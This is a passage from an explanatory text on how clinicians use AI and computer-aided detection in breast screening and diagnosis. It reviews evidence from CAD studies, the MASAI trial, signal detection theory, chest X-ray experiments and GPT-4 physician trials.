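A factory could measure this fairly cheaply by borrowing the airports' method of slipping known defects onto the line. It could switch the heat map on for some shifts and off for others, then count how many of the planted defective boards inspectors catch. Running the test at the start and end of night shifts would also show how far the working baseline falls below a rested inspector's performance.

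## Breast screening: from computer-aided detection to the MASAI trial

In breast screening, as in baggage screening, nearly every image shows nothing dangerous. Fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer when she attends, so a reader looks through many normal mammograms (X-rays of the breast) for each one that shows a tumour. Unlike airports, which seldom learn which threats their screeners missed, health services often find out, because a missed tumour usually grows until a doctor diagnoses it, and cancer registries record the diagnosis. Researchers have therefore been able to test two generations of second-opinion software in ordinary clinics as well as in the laboratory.

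A reader who sees something suspicious recalls the woman for more tests. Each recall counts as a flag in the readers' sensitivity and specificity below.

### Two marks per woman

The older software, computer-aided detection (CAD), searches a mammogram for patterns that might be cancer, such as specks of calcium or dense masses, and marks each one. The radiologist is supposed to read the images first, then check the marks for anything they overlooked. The designers meant CAD only to draw attention to these spots, leaving the radiologist to judge whether they are malignant.

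The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998. Early studies mostly counted how many known cancers the programs marked, and the programs did well by that measure. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites an evaluation in which ImageChecker marked about 90% of cancers and placed an average of about two marks per woman. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, the program would place roughly 2,000 marks on those 1,000 women's mammograms, and fewer than 1 in 200 of the marks would point to a tumour.

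Good test results did not persuade many clinics to use computer-aided detection (CAD). In 2001, American radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. CAD cost the country more than $400 million a year, and clinics received the fee whether or not the software found any additional cancers.

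### CAD in American clinics

Researchers followed 43 screening centres in three American states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the centres installed ImageChecker during that time, and the table compares those seven before and after installation.

| | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
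| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The increase in false alarms is far too large to be due to chance, but the increase in sensitivity could easily be, because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. The researchers estimated that CAD led to 157 more recalls and 15 more biopsies for each additional cancer found. Even that estimate seems generous to CAD, since it matches what one gets by assuming the gain in sensitivity was real.

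The additional cancer might also have been ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and often develop slowly. DCIS made up 28% of the cancers that these centres found before CAD and 37% afterwards. CAD is good at marking specks of calcium, which are a common sign of DCIS.

Most of the profession rejected the study, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists pan study critical of computer-aided detection*, though prominent radiologists agreed that misuse of CAD was worrying. Doubt was reasonable because the study had not randomised which centres used CAD, and the radiologists at those centres were new to it and mostly working with film.

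Lehman and colleagues addressed several of these objections by studying 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. The baseline was radiologists doing their normal job without CAD, and nobody recorded how tired they were.

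So CAD no longer caused additional false alarms, but it brought no benefit either. Radiologists may have learned to disregard the marks. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, even on the most optimistic view of CAD, a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find one cancer that they would otherwise have missed. That many false marks are likely to cause alert fatigue.

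Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill, but they read only 12% of their mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's average rate. The clinics without CAD may also have differed in other ways. Lehman and colleagues advised caution about this result, and it is too weak to show that CAD made radiologists miss cancers.

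CAD did better in Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomised trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. Among women whose mammograms were read both ways, one reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers found 199. Single readers with CAD recalled slightly more women than pairs of readers did, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

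This is hard to reconcile with the American results, because two readers generally find more small cancers than one. Recall rates may partly explain the difference. American radiologists were already recalling about one woman in ten, so they had probably flagged many of the doubtful spots that CAD would mark. Readers who recall fewer women leave more for the software to add.

### Cancers that CAD failed to mark

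Averages like these combine the cases in which CAD was right with those in which it was wrong. Alberdi and colleagues wanted to know what readers do when CAD is wrong, but an earlier British trial had too few such cases to show this. So they assembled mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and chose many cancers that ImageChecker had missed. Twenty screening readers judged the mammograms with CAD. When these readers found surprisingly few cancers, the researchers asked 19 others to judge the same mammograms without CAD.

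| What CAD did | Number of cancers | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |

The gap is largest for cancers with no marks at all, which suggests omission errors. These readers were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, but reading first didn't protect them. When a program marks most mammograms, one without marks can seem reassuring. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers searched less carefully when they saw no marks. Others may have noticed an abnormality but dismissed it because CAD had not marked it, although CAD was not designed to judge what a reader has already found.

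The readers do not seem to have realised how badly CAD was performing. It missed two-thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with about a third in the earlier trial. Ten of the 20 readers filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought CAD had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful because there were fewer distracting ones.

The true effect is probably smaller than the gap in the table. Experienced readers judged six of the cancers practically invisible, and excluding those six, the figures for unmarked cancers are 33% with CAD and 54% without. The researchers also could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group without CAD did better even on cancers that CAD had marked correctly, and it recalled more healthy women (14% compared with 10%), so its members may have been more willing to recall women in general. Subtracting the 9-point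 gap on correctly marked cancers from the 25-point gap on unmarked ones leaves about 16 points that might be due to the missing marks.

Correct alerts greatly helped the students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, but Alberdi and colleagues found no sign that correct marks helped their readers, so there was no apparent benefit to offset the harm when CAD failed. *The message matters*, a paper on how the wording of CAD's advice affects people, describes other laboratory experiments in which correct marks did reduce misses. When CAD failed to mark a cancer, though, people were more likely to miss it than they would have been without CAD.

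### A simulated AI that was wrong in 12 cases

Modern AI can judge a mammogram as a whole as well as mark suspicious areas. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how far such a judgement could mislead radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suspicious and guides what doctors do next. The researchers chose a rating for each mammogram and presented it as an AI's suggestion. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

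| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of the ratings wrong. The least experienced were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the mammogram was. In a clinic, such errors would lead to unnecessary tests more often than to missed cancers.

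The radiologists did not always follow the AI, since they gave the wrong rating in about a fifth of the cases where its suggestion was right. If these percentages held throughout the main 40 mammograms, the least experienced group was right about 62% of the time and the most experienced about 71%. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time, so only the most experienced group was as accurate as the AI alone.

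The experiment's main weakness is that nobody rated the mammograms without AI. The figures compare how the same radiologists did with good advice on some mammograms and bad advice on others. We can't tell how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway, or whether the AI helped or harmed them overall. The most experienced group also had only five members. The researchers chose the 30% error rate for the main set, so the results can't be used to estimate how often real products mislead people.

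A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the radiologist followed the AI, because BI-RADS has several categories and the radiologist may have chosen one that was neither correct nor the AI's suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, used a stricter test that counts an answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's mistake. However, Dratsch and colleagues separately measured how far ratings shifted towards the AI's suggestions, and the drop in accuracy is probably too large for difficult cases to explain all of it.

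Dratsch's suggested safeguards include showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023). That sense of accountability may be hard to create, as Mosier and colleagues found with airline pilots.

AI advice appears to have a much gentler effect when it comes from a real product and readers have already made their own judgement. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked ten trainee radiologists to rate 112 examinations unaided. Four weeks later, the trainees saw their own ratings again, along with the output of a commercial AI, and changed 9.7% of them. Unaided, they had rated as suspicious 72.0% of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious; with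 the AI, this rose to 82.3%. Some of that improvement may come from looking twice, because no group took a second look without AI. The study also compared the ratings with the experts' opinion rather than a confirmed diagnosis.

### Three results from the same mammograms

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) includes the comparison with unaided reading that Dratsch and colleagues left out. The study used old screening mammograms from 758 Swedish women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, read the set without AI and again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI system. Each mammogram had two readers, and a pair of radiologists discussed it if either reader had flagged it.

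| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original readers, in routine screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study readers without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study readers with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone, before any discussion | 69% | 96% |

The first two rows show how much a human baseline can depend on the setting. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study readers gradually noticed how common cancer was in the set and became more willing to recall women. Someone who compared the AI with these readers would conclude that it misses too many cancers. The same AI looks more sensitive than the original readers and only slightly less specific.

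With AI, the study readers found 23 fewer cancers and raised 71 fewer false alarms. The system moved them towards its own balance between missed cancers and false alarms, a balance its operators had set to suit ordinary screening. After seeing the AI's output, the first and second readers withdrew a suspicion 168 times and added one only six times. They were right to withdraw it in 111 cases, but the other 57 women had cancer.

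Half of the women in this set had cancer, so the ratio is less alarming than it would be in a clinic. In ordinary screening, far more of the suspicions that readers withdraw would be false. The readers always used AI in the later session, so practice may explain some of the difference, including a fall in average reading time from 21 seconds to 13.

### The MASAI trial

Laboratory test sets can't settle whether a screening programme should use AI. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI in routine screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard Swedish method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

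In the AI group, the software estimated the risk that each examination showed cancer. One radiologist read the lower-risk examinations and two read the higher-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who made all recall decisions.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. They matter because a program can find more tumours at screening without preventing any of the harm from missed tumours. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The detection rates in the table are from an earlier analysis, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), as summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review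 of AI in diagnosis. The counts are calculated from the rates and the group sizes given in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 (about 339) | 5.0 (about 264) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 (about 82) | 1.76 (about 93) |
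| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading also cut the radiologists' workload by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, and the standard is two per woman, then nearly nine in ten women in the AI group had their mammogram read by only one radiologist.

The MASAI trial compared AI-supported reading with standard practice, a demanding baseline because two radiologists read each mammogram. AI-supported reading still missed nearly a fifth of the cancers eventually diagnosed, compared with about a quarter for standard reading.

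### Did AI reduce interval cancers by 12%?

ecancer's announcement of the result, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. The figure comes from dividing 1.55 by 1.76, which gives 0.88. This is the difference observed among the women in the trial, but the trial doesn't establish that AI caused it.

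MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to tolerate an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher, or about 35 more cancers per 100,000 women. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its target because the top of that range is below 1.20. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the range includes 1.00, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

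MASAI counted 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11. By chance, a count of rare events typically varies by about its square root, so the difference between two independent counts of this size would typically vary by about √(82 + 93), or 13, even if the two methods were equally good. If AI really does reduce interval cancers by 12%, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of showing it, roughly 11 times as many as MASAI had.

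The same caution applies to the types of interval cancer. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 2 cm or otherwise more advanced (38 against 48), or of a more aggressive subtype (43 against 59). These differences all favor the AI group, but Gommers and colleagues reported them only descriptively. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 43 against 59 about one time in nine.

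Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* called MASAI the first demonstration that AI improves the outcomes of breast cancer patients, but the trial did not measure deaths. The title of AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* can't be right, since interval cancers are by definition the ones that screening doesn't find. Its text correctly describes the number in the two groups as comparable.

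MASAI is still good evidence that a clinic can cut a large share of its readings while keeping interval cancers within the chosen limit, which matters a great deal to a programme that is short of radiologists.

### What were the additional cancers?

The increase in sensitivity (p = 0.031) is better established than the reduction in interval cancers, but it is easy to misread. The trial calculated sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers. Finding more cancers at screening therefore raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If that number had stayed at 93, with 339 cancers found at screening, sensitivity would have been 78.5%, so about two-thirds of the improvement would have appeared even if AI had prevented no interval cancers.

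AI-supported reading found about 75 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of tumours, so unless the AI group happened to have more, most of the additional cancers would otherwise have gone undetected for at least two years. Finding them early may save lives if they would eventually have become dangerous. But some might never have caused any trouble. Detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis, and treating them is harmful.

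Sensitivity improved for invasive cancer but not for cancer in situ, which is slightly reassuring about overdiagnosis. However, in situ cancers rarely come to light between screenings (about 7 in the AI group and 4 in the other), so sensitivity is a poor guide to whether AI finds too many of them. Sánchez notes that none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Later screening rounds should help show whether AI causes overdiagnosis, because if it mainly finds the same cancers sooner, there will be fewer left to find next time.

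### Why did the newer aid do better?

Better software is the most obvious explanation. The AI that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used flagged 69% of the women with cancer and 4% of the others. Among 1,000 women, 7 of whom have cancer, it would flag about 44, and about 5 of those would have cancer. About one in nine flags would therefore be right, compared with fewer than one in 200 of ImageChecker's marks, so a radiologist has good reason to look carefully at each flag. The comparison is rough, because it compares flagged women with individual marks, and MASAI used different software.

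MASAI also used the software differently. CAD added marks to every mammogram without reducing radiologists' work, while the AI in MASAI directed a second radiologist to the women most likely to have cancer. Cancer is more common in that group, which should counteract the low-prevalence effect that affects baggage screeners. In the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the study readers also found far more cancers when cancer was common than the original readers had. But they raised many more false alarms, whereas specificity in MASAI did not fall.

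Most women in the AI group had only one radiologist read their mammograms, so a second reader doesn't explain the group's results. A second reader also isn't a dependable safeguard when both readers can see the same AI output. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had two readers examine every mammogram and discuss every suspicious finding, yet the readers still missed cancers with AI that they would have caught without it. A second reader probably helps more by reading difficult cases selected by the software than by repeating work on easy ones.

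The software's error rate may matter most. Alberdi and colleagues chose cases so that CAD missed two-thirds of the cancers, and Dratsch and colleagues made their AI wrong in 30% of the main set. People who give a system too much weight will come to little harm if it is seldom wrong. Suppose that the least experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment would have been right 70% of the time unaided. Their accuracy with AI was 79.7% when it was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, so the AI would have to be right in a share *a* of cases such that:

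79.7*a* + 19.8(1 − *a*) > 70

This holds when *a* is above about 84%. The same radiologists, with the same bias, would be worse off with an AI that was right 80% of the time and better off with one that was right 90% of the time. The laboratory results and MASAI can therefore both be correct. The experiments show what happens to a patient when the software fails, while the trial's results cover all patients, including the many for whom the software worked.

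MASAI tested the software, the triage and the marks together, so it can't show how much each of these differences contributed. A trial with a third group, in which AI chose the number of readers but showed them no marks, would separate the effect of allocating attention from the effect of advice. The total of 82 interval cancers also doesn't show whether the software repeatedly gives low risk scores to one unusual kind of tumour. A lone radiologist who sees a low score may be in the same position as a reader looking at one of Alberdi's unmarked mammograms.

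### Screening programmes that already use AI

Several programmes in Sweden and Denmark have already introduced AI, mainly because they are short of staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. Randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. When the final MASAI results appeared, AuntMinnieEurope described MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results.

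An earlier trial at the same Swedish site tested another way to improve screening, tomosynthesis, which builds a nearly three-dimensional image of the breast. ScienceBlog reports that tomosynthesis had a similar sensitivity and interval cancer rate to AI-supported mammography, but led to more recalls and needed more expensive imaging. For a programme choosing where to spend its money, comparing AI with tomosynthesis may be more useful than comparing it with two radiologists reading ordinary mammograms.

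Programmes outside Scandinavia may not get the same results. A clinic that already uses one reader per mammogram can't cut its readings by 44% by dropping the second, and its radiologists may recall women much more readily than Swedish radiologists do. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues advise clinics to track their screening results closely after introducing AI. A change in recall rates will show within weeks, but interval cancers take two years to count. At MASAI's rates, a programme that screens 20,000 women a year would expect only about 30 interval cancers from each year's screening, too few to detect a 20% increase reliably.

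## Radiologists and physicians given AI predictions: why pairs fall short

The MASAI trial had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software's judgement. In experiments that test the person, the system and the pair separately, the pair does worse on average than its better member. This is surprising because a second source of information should not make someone's decisions worse. The theory of combining two judgements helps explain why it can.

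### How good could a pair be?

Signal detection theory assumes that a judge looking at a case forms an impression of how strongly the evidence points to a problem. Cases with a problem give stronger impressions on average, but impressions vary, so some harmless cases look worse than some dangerous ones. d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impressions for the two kinds of case, divided by the spread within each kind. A judge who guesses has a d′ of 0, and one who is almost never wrong has a d′ of about 5.

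Researchers work it out from the judge's answers:

d′ = *z*(sensitivity) − *z*(1 − specificity)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. If half of the cases contain a problem and the judge doesn't favour either answer, someone who is right 77% of the time has a d′ of about 1.5, and an aid that is right 93% of the time has a d′ of 2.95.

The best way to combine two independent judges is to multiply each one's impression by that judge's d′ and add the results. The distance between the two kinds of case then becomes d′₁² + d′₂², and the spread becomes the square root of the same sum. Dividing distance by spread gives:

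d′ of the ideal pair = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

For the aid and the person above, this is √(2.95² + 1.5²), or 3.31, which means being right about 95% of the time. In 1,000 cases, the person alone would make about 230 errors, the aid alone 70, and the ideal pair 49. Perhaps surprisingly, the person can improve on the aid's results despite being much less accurate.

They help much less if the same cases mislead both judges. If *r* is the correlation between the random parts of their impressions, the best possible result becomes:

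d′ of the ideal pair = √[(d′₁² + d′₂² − 2*r*d′₁d′₂) ÷ (1 − *r*²)]

| Correlation (*r*) | Ideal pair is right | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 49 |
| 0.25 | 93.7% | 63 |
| 0.5 | 93.0% | 70 |

At a correlation of about 0.5, the person's opinion adds no information to the aid's prediction, so even a perfect method of combining the two is no more accurate than the aid alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of such teams, includes a similar term for correlated errors and connects it to research in which people who could influence one another came to think more alike, which can make a group less accurate.

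A radiologist and an AI that examine the same X-ray will share some errors. A colleague who knows something the AI doesn't, such as the patient's history, may therefore be more useful than a more accurate one who sees only the X-ray.

### Sorting dots with a 93% accurate aid

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how close people come to ideal performance with a decision aid. In three laboratory experiments, 113 adults in Australia judged whether pictures made of blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. They worked both alone and with an aid they knew was right 93% of the time. After each picture, they learned whether their answer was correct.

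Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. An ideal pair would have reached about 96%. Participants would have scored higher by copying the aid every time, and lower by settling each disagreement with a coin toss.

People using the aid mainly erred by relying on it too little. When the aid indicated "orange", they correctly required less evidence of their own to answer "orange", but they lowered their threshold only about half as far as they should have.

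In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was, and a higher number meant it was more likely to be right. Participants could have deferred to the aid when the number was high and relied on their own judgment when it was low. They did no better than those who saw only the aid's answer, so they probably ignored the number. Awarding points for correct answers also made little difference. Participants had nothing at stake and hundreds of similar pictures to sort, so they may not have thought the extra effort worthwhile.

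### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Professionals have more reason to make an effort, and they often have knowledge that the software lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The radiologists examined chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients, estimated the probability of various abnormalities, and recommended whether to treat or follow up.

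The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, both or neither. Some radiologists judged the same patients with and without AI, so the researchers could see how the predictions changed each one's opinion. The AI was CheXpert, an academic system from 2019 that was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used no other information about the patient.

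Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each answer with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. "Accuracy" here means agreement with those specialists, who could be wrong. The main analysis covered two broad kinds of abnormality, one in the lungs and one around the heart.

The study measured accuracy by AUC, which is the chance that a judge gives a higher probability to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. CheXpert scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined CheXpert's prediction with a radiologist's unaided estimate scored 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists.

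That gain of 0.03 is smaller than independent judges would achieve. If a radiologist who scored 0.80 made errors unrelated to the AI's, their combined score would be about 0.91 by the square-root formula. Much of the difference is probably because the radiologists and the AI used overlapping information from the X-ray.

Real radiologists did not achieve even the smaller gain. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate and took 4% longer. But seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' view.

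The AI had large effects in both directions, which roughly cancelled out on average. It helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It made radiologists less accurate when its own prediction was uncertain, or when they had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong.

### Two mistakes in using the AI's evidence

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. They described a radiologist's final opinion with this formula:

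log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(the radiologist's own odds)

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. For a perfect reasoner, the weights on the AI's evidence (*b*) and on the radiologist's own evidence (*d*) are both 1. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own. The researchers call this "automation neglect", a form of under-reliance.

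The AI sometimes did harm because radiologists treated its predictions as independent evidence when those predictions partly reflected something the radiologists had already seen. The paper calls this "signal dependence neglect". Under-reliance alone can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the probability at 40%. The AI predicts 30%. Taken alone, that prediction seems to be further evidence of disease because it is well above 10%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's probability rises to about 50%. But the AI has examined the same shadow. If it normally predicts 60% for shadows like this one, a prediction of 30% should lower the radiologist's estimate.

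The researchers used their model to sort the radiologists' assessments by the effect this mistake should have. The table shows how the AI changed the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the radiologists' probabilities and the specialists' answer.

| Predicted effect of treating the AI's evidence as independent | Share of assessments | Actual change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| AI should still help | 25.1% | −0.095 |
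| AI could help or harm | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Radiologist should move the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

A negative number means the AI helped. The large improvement in a quarter of the assessments almost exactly cancels the smaller losses in the rest. The model describes behaviour and can't show what the radiologists were thinking, but it fits these results better than under-reliance alone, which would have produced an improvement in all three groups.

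### Should radiologists and AI divide the cases?

If radiologists can't combine the AI's evidence with their own, a hospital could stop asking them to do so. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with AI, weighing the cost of wrong decisions against about $10 of a radiologist's time per patient.

The best policy for shadows in the lungs let the AI decide almost every case if a miss cost less than $100. If misses were very costly, radiologists took part in about half of the cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. The policy gave people the cases in which the AI wasn't confident. The version with the fewest costly errors was more accurate than sending every case to a radiologist, and it saved $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient.

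This is a strong argument against showing everyone the AI's output by default. It is weaker as a plan for a hospital, because nobody in the experiment worked under such a policy. The researchers acknowledge that radiologists may judge cases differently if they know the AI sends them only the difficult ones. Real patients can also have several conditions at once, while the calculation covered one at a time. MASAI's triage was more cautious, since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

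Letting the AI decide alone also removes the person who might notice an unanticipated kind of error. Average accuracy is a poor measure of how much that protection is worth. A hospital could have radiologists check a random sample of the AI's cases, which would take far less time than checking all of them and might reveal a recurring fault.

Training might reduce the need to divide cases, because the same calculation assigned far more of them to a radiologist with AI when it assumed that the radiologist combined the evidence correctly. The radiologists in this experiment saw 50 examples of the AI's predictions before they began, but they still made the two mistakes.

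### Do other experiments find the same thing?

In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI pairs fell short by an average of 0.23 (in Hedges' *g*), but the result varied with whether the person or the AI was better alone. Pairs beat the person by 0.46 when the person was better, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

The type of task also mattered. Pairs fell short by 0.27 when they chose among fixed options, as in diagnosis, but were 0.19 ahead when they created something, such as a piece of writing. That lead could be chance, since it came from only 34 results. Showing the AI's confidence or explaining its answer made no significant difference overall, which fits the dot experiments.

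The shortfall may be slightly overstated. Experimenters learn which member was better only after measuring both, and picking the higher of two imprecise scores tends to overstate that member's performance. Someone choosing between a person and an AI in advance will sometimes choose wrongly. This is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.54, but it could explain some of the average shortfall.

In the 2026 update on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This supports the case for dividing work, although splitting one task into parts differs from assigning whole cases to either the person or the AI. Explanations were also associated with larger improvements over people working alone. Both findings come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between those experiments could explain them.

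Many medical studies can't show whether a clinician working with AI outperformed the AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 of them also reported how the AI did alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies of cancer imaging. Average sensitivity was 66% without AI and 79% with it, and average specificity was 82% without AI and 87% with it. The paper reports that the overall improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant. Still, the averages suggest that Agarwal's result for one chest X-ray system may not hold for others.

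### Would people do better with practice?

Most experiments give people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Only ten papers included conditions where people learned the right answer after each case.

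Pairs without feedback did 0.17 worse than their better member, while pairs with feedback did 0.12 better. When the AI explained its answers, pairs did 0.31 worse without feedback and 0.30 better with it. An explanation may be persuasive whether or not the AI is right, and people need to see the outcomes to learn which explanations to trust.

Combining explanations with feedback is promising but far from settled. The favourable figure comes from only 24 results and is uncertain enough to include no benefit. None of the papers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Bartlett and McCarley gave feedback after every picture, and their participants still did worse than the aid, but the aid gave no explanations, so participants had less to learn from.

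Radiologists would find it hard to get such feedback at work, because they may never hear what happened to a patient, and the answer for a suspected cancer can take years. A hospital could instead have them practise on old cases with known outcomes, including some that its own AI got wrong.

### Physicians with GPT-4

Language models give physicians more flexible advice, because physicians can ask questions and challenge the answers. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomly assigned 50 American physicians in late 2023 to use their normal reference sources either with or without GPT-4, the OpenAI model then available in the paid version of ChatGPT. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients.

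Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored both the physicians' diagnoses and their reasoning. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. After adjustment, the groups differed by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. Sánchez points out that this excludes a large improvement but not a modest one. Physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck with their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

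GPT-4's lead over the physicians also needs qualification. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, while the physicians had to write their own. Most of the 19 points in each case were for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each, which a language model does quickly and thoroughly, and only 4 depended on the final diagnosis and next steps. The physicians also had no chance to use their skill at questioning and examining patients, because people had already gathered and summarised the relevant facts.

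### Should the AI give its opinion first?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues at Stanford, Microsoft and other institutions used the same six cases to test a more structured way of working with AI. They gave GPT-4 custom instructions to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and comment on any disagreements. They randomly assigned 70 physicians to see the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own.

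| | Goh and colleagues | Everett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | November to December 2023 | December 2024 to January 2025 |
| AI | GPT-4 in ChatGPT | GPT-4 with custom instructions |
| Physicians without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Physicians with AI | 76% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) |
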